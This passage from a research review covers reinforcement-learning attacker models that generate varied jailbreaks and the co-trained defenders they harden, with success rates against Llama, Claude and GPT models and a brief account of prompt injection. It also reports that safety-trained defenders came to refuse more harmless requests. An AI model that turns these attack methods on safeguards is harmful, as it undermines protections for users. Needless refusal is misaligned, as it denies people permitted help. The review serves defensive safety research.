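The first term is large when a script uses tactics that are rare in its group. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes scripts that mix many tactics. Suppose three of four eligible scripts use only tactic A and the fourth uses only tactic B. The second term is then zero, and the rewards are $-\log 0.75 = 0.29$ for each A script and $-\log 0.25 = 1.39$ for the B script. After standardization, B's advantage is 1.73 and each A script's is −0.58. If all four scripts used only A, their rewards would be equal and none would have an advantage. This reward can therefore preserve a rare tactic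 but can't restore one that the attacker no longer tries.

The fine reward compares the scripts' vectors after removing the part that reflects the goal. A script gets a higher reward if it differs from the most similar script in its group and from similar scripts earlier in training. This discourages the attacker from reusing one persona or layout for every goal.

The table shows results on HarmBench, with success rates in percent:

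| Attacker | Diversity | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@1 | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@10 | Claude Opus 4.6, ASR@10 | GPT-5-mini, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 0.197 | 70.6 | 98.1 | 24.5 | 23.3 |
| TROJail | 0.366 | 61.6 | 80.5 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| CoFiBreak | 0.363 | 68.6 | 98.1 | 52.8 | 35.2 |

CoFiBreak was about as varied as TROJail and about as successful as SEMA against the training target, Llama-3.1-8B. Against the two newer models, it succeeded on far more HarmBench goals than SEMA, though SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini on AdvBench (26.9% compared with 20.0%). The comparison with TROJail is less fair because Song and colleagues replayed stored messages against the newer models, so TROJail couldn't adapt to those models' replies.

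A separate list of 397 narrow tactics, which was not used in training, provides better evidence of varied tactics. On three commercial models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many of these tactics as SEMA for the same number of successful attacks. The most common successful tactics also differed between targets, so an attacker with only a few tactics could miss the main weakness of a model it wasn't trained on. This may help explain why CoFiBreak transfers better.

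Song and colleagues removed parts of the method in a smaller test with 30 goals and five scripts per goal:

| Version | ASR@1 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No coarse reward | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No fine reward | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Goal not removed from the vectors | 70.7% | 0.220 |
| No real success threshold | 41.3% | 0.321 |

The success threshold matters most. Without it, the attacker was more varied but succeeded much less often. The other differences in success are small for a test of 30 goals. The fine reward contributed more to measured diversity than the coarse one, but diversity was measured as a distance between vectors, which favours the fine reward. Counting the tactics each version used would test the coarse reward better.

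But when the researchers roughly doubled the weight of the diversity rewards, success with five scripts fell from 93.3% to 73.3%. The coarse reward also uses a fixed list of tactics, so it gives the attacker no credit for inventing one that isn't on the list.

### Does a learning defender keep the attacker varied?

A defender that learns should reduce the reward for repeating a tactic. Suppose tactic A gets a reward of 0.8 and tactic B gets 0.6. With $b = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.4. If the defender then learns to resist A and its reward falls to 0.4, the same formula divides the odds by 7.4, and the attacker should move to B. The attacker could end up using several tactics at once, or it could switch from mostly using one tactic to mostly using another.

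Tan and colleagues' results support co-training, which means training attacker and defender together. Their method, TriPlay-RL, trains the attacker, the defender and the judge in turn. The table shows the variety score for each combination:

| | With diversity penalty | Without diversity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Defender and judge also learn | 0.588 | 0.514 |
| Attacker trained alone | 0.156 | 0.004 |

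In this experiment, co-training preserved far more variety than the penalty did. But the judge also changed in the co-trained runs, so the benefit may not come from the defender alone.

Liu and colleagues also found that self-play kept attacks varied throughout training, but a learning defender was not enough by itself. Their attacker and defender normally write private reasoning before each message. When the researchers removed this step, self-play produced less varied attacks than any other setup, including training the attacker alone.

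Tava's second study followed the comparison for longer. These are the shares of diversity that the attacker retained:

| | Defender learns | Defender frozen | Defender learns, attacker learns at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 iterations | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| After 24 iterations | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

The learning defender seemed to have prevented most of the loss after 12 iterations, but after 24 it made almost no difference. Tava concludes that defender updates delay the loss by about six iterations but don't prevent it. A lower learning rate delayed it further, partly because that attacker also took longer to become successful.

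Slower progress explains only part of the delay. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the attacker facing a learning defender had kept 93% of its diversity, while the one facing a frozen defender had kept 68%. Once at least 70% succeeded, the figures were 55% and 51%.

Each setting had only one run, so the size of the delay is uncertain. The first two runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversity differed by 0.16 at that point. The three runs from the first study, which also had a learning defender, retained 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 iterations. The new run's 0.891 was therefore unusually high, and a typical benefit at that stage may be closer to 0.27 than to 0.40.

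The studies may be consistent with one another. Tava's defender received only a short round of training after every two attacker iterations, and it never fully blocked the tactics the attacker used most. In the last four iterations, 57% to 65% of the attacks in training still succeeded. In Self-RedTeam, attacker and defender share one model and learn from the same games, so the defender may respond faster. TriPlay-RL's attacker also received examples of nine different techniques, while Tava's received none. Co-training probably preserves variety only if the defender learns fast enough that the attacker's most common tactic stops earning reward. None of these studies varied the defender's training to test this, and all three used single-turn attacks.

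### What the defenders learned

Liu and colleagues support self-play with a theorem about a game in which the attacker tries to lower the judge's score for the defender's reply and the defender tries to raise it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so its average score there is at least zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply with a negative score, the attacker could do better by always sending it, so no such prompt exists at equilibrium.

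The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and it assumes the attacker would find any weak point. An attacker that has collapsed onto one tactic may keep failing with it when another would work, so training can appear to have settled while the defender is still vulnerable.

Self-play made defenders safer but far from secure. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, it lowered the attack success rate against a 14-billion-parameter model from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training the same model on fixed attacks lowered the rate to 50.5%. Self-play helped less against multi-turn attacks, with X-Teaming's success rate falling from 76% to 66%.

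OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is also a self-play attacker. It mainly targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in outside material, such as a web page, to redirect a model that reads it. Its setting is therefore closer to Slingshot's than to a persuasive conversation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained both sides with GRPO, again with single-turn attacks. They first trained the attacker alone, because an untrained attacker was too easy to defeat and gave the defender little to learn from. The larger of two attackers produced the safer defender. These are attack success rates against that 7-billion-parameter defender, in percent:

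| Test | Before co-training | With a 7B attacker | With a 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |

The defender improved least on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people have shared online. The researchers suggest that their attacker used too narrow a set of framings to prepare the defender for such prompts. AdvGame, another co-training method, cut the DAN rate to 10.3%, so co-training itself doesn't prevent improvement on DAN. But the two methods differ in many ways, and nobody has tested the researchers' explanation by retraining this defender against a more varied attacker.

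The safer defender also answered fewer harmless requests. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, its answer rate fell from 99.2% to 88.8% with the larger attacker and to 95.6% with the smaller one. To discourage needless refusals, TriPlay-RL rewards its defender more for a safe, useful answer than for a plain refusal. After ten rounds, JailbreakBench attacks succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter defender 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%, and its reasoning ability had changed little.

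That reward depends on a judge that can distinguish useful answers from refusals. TriPlay-RL's 14-billion-parameter judge classified replies as unsafe, refusing or helpful with 98.2% accuracy after training, but its 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 56.2%. Training the judge along with the other two models therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable reward.

TRACE takes a more targeted approach for conversations by training the target on the critical turns, so that it can learn to respond safely before the final request. This should help most when a few turns account for the attack's success. But the data can only cover tactics that TRACE's attacker still uses, so a collapsed attacker would leave the same gaps in the defence.
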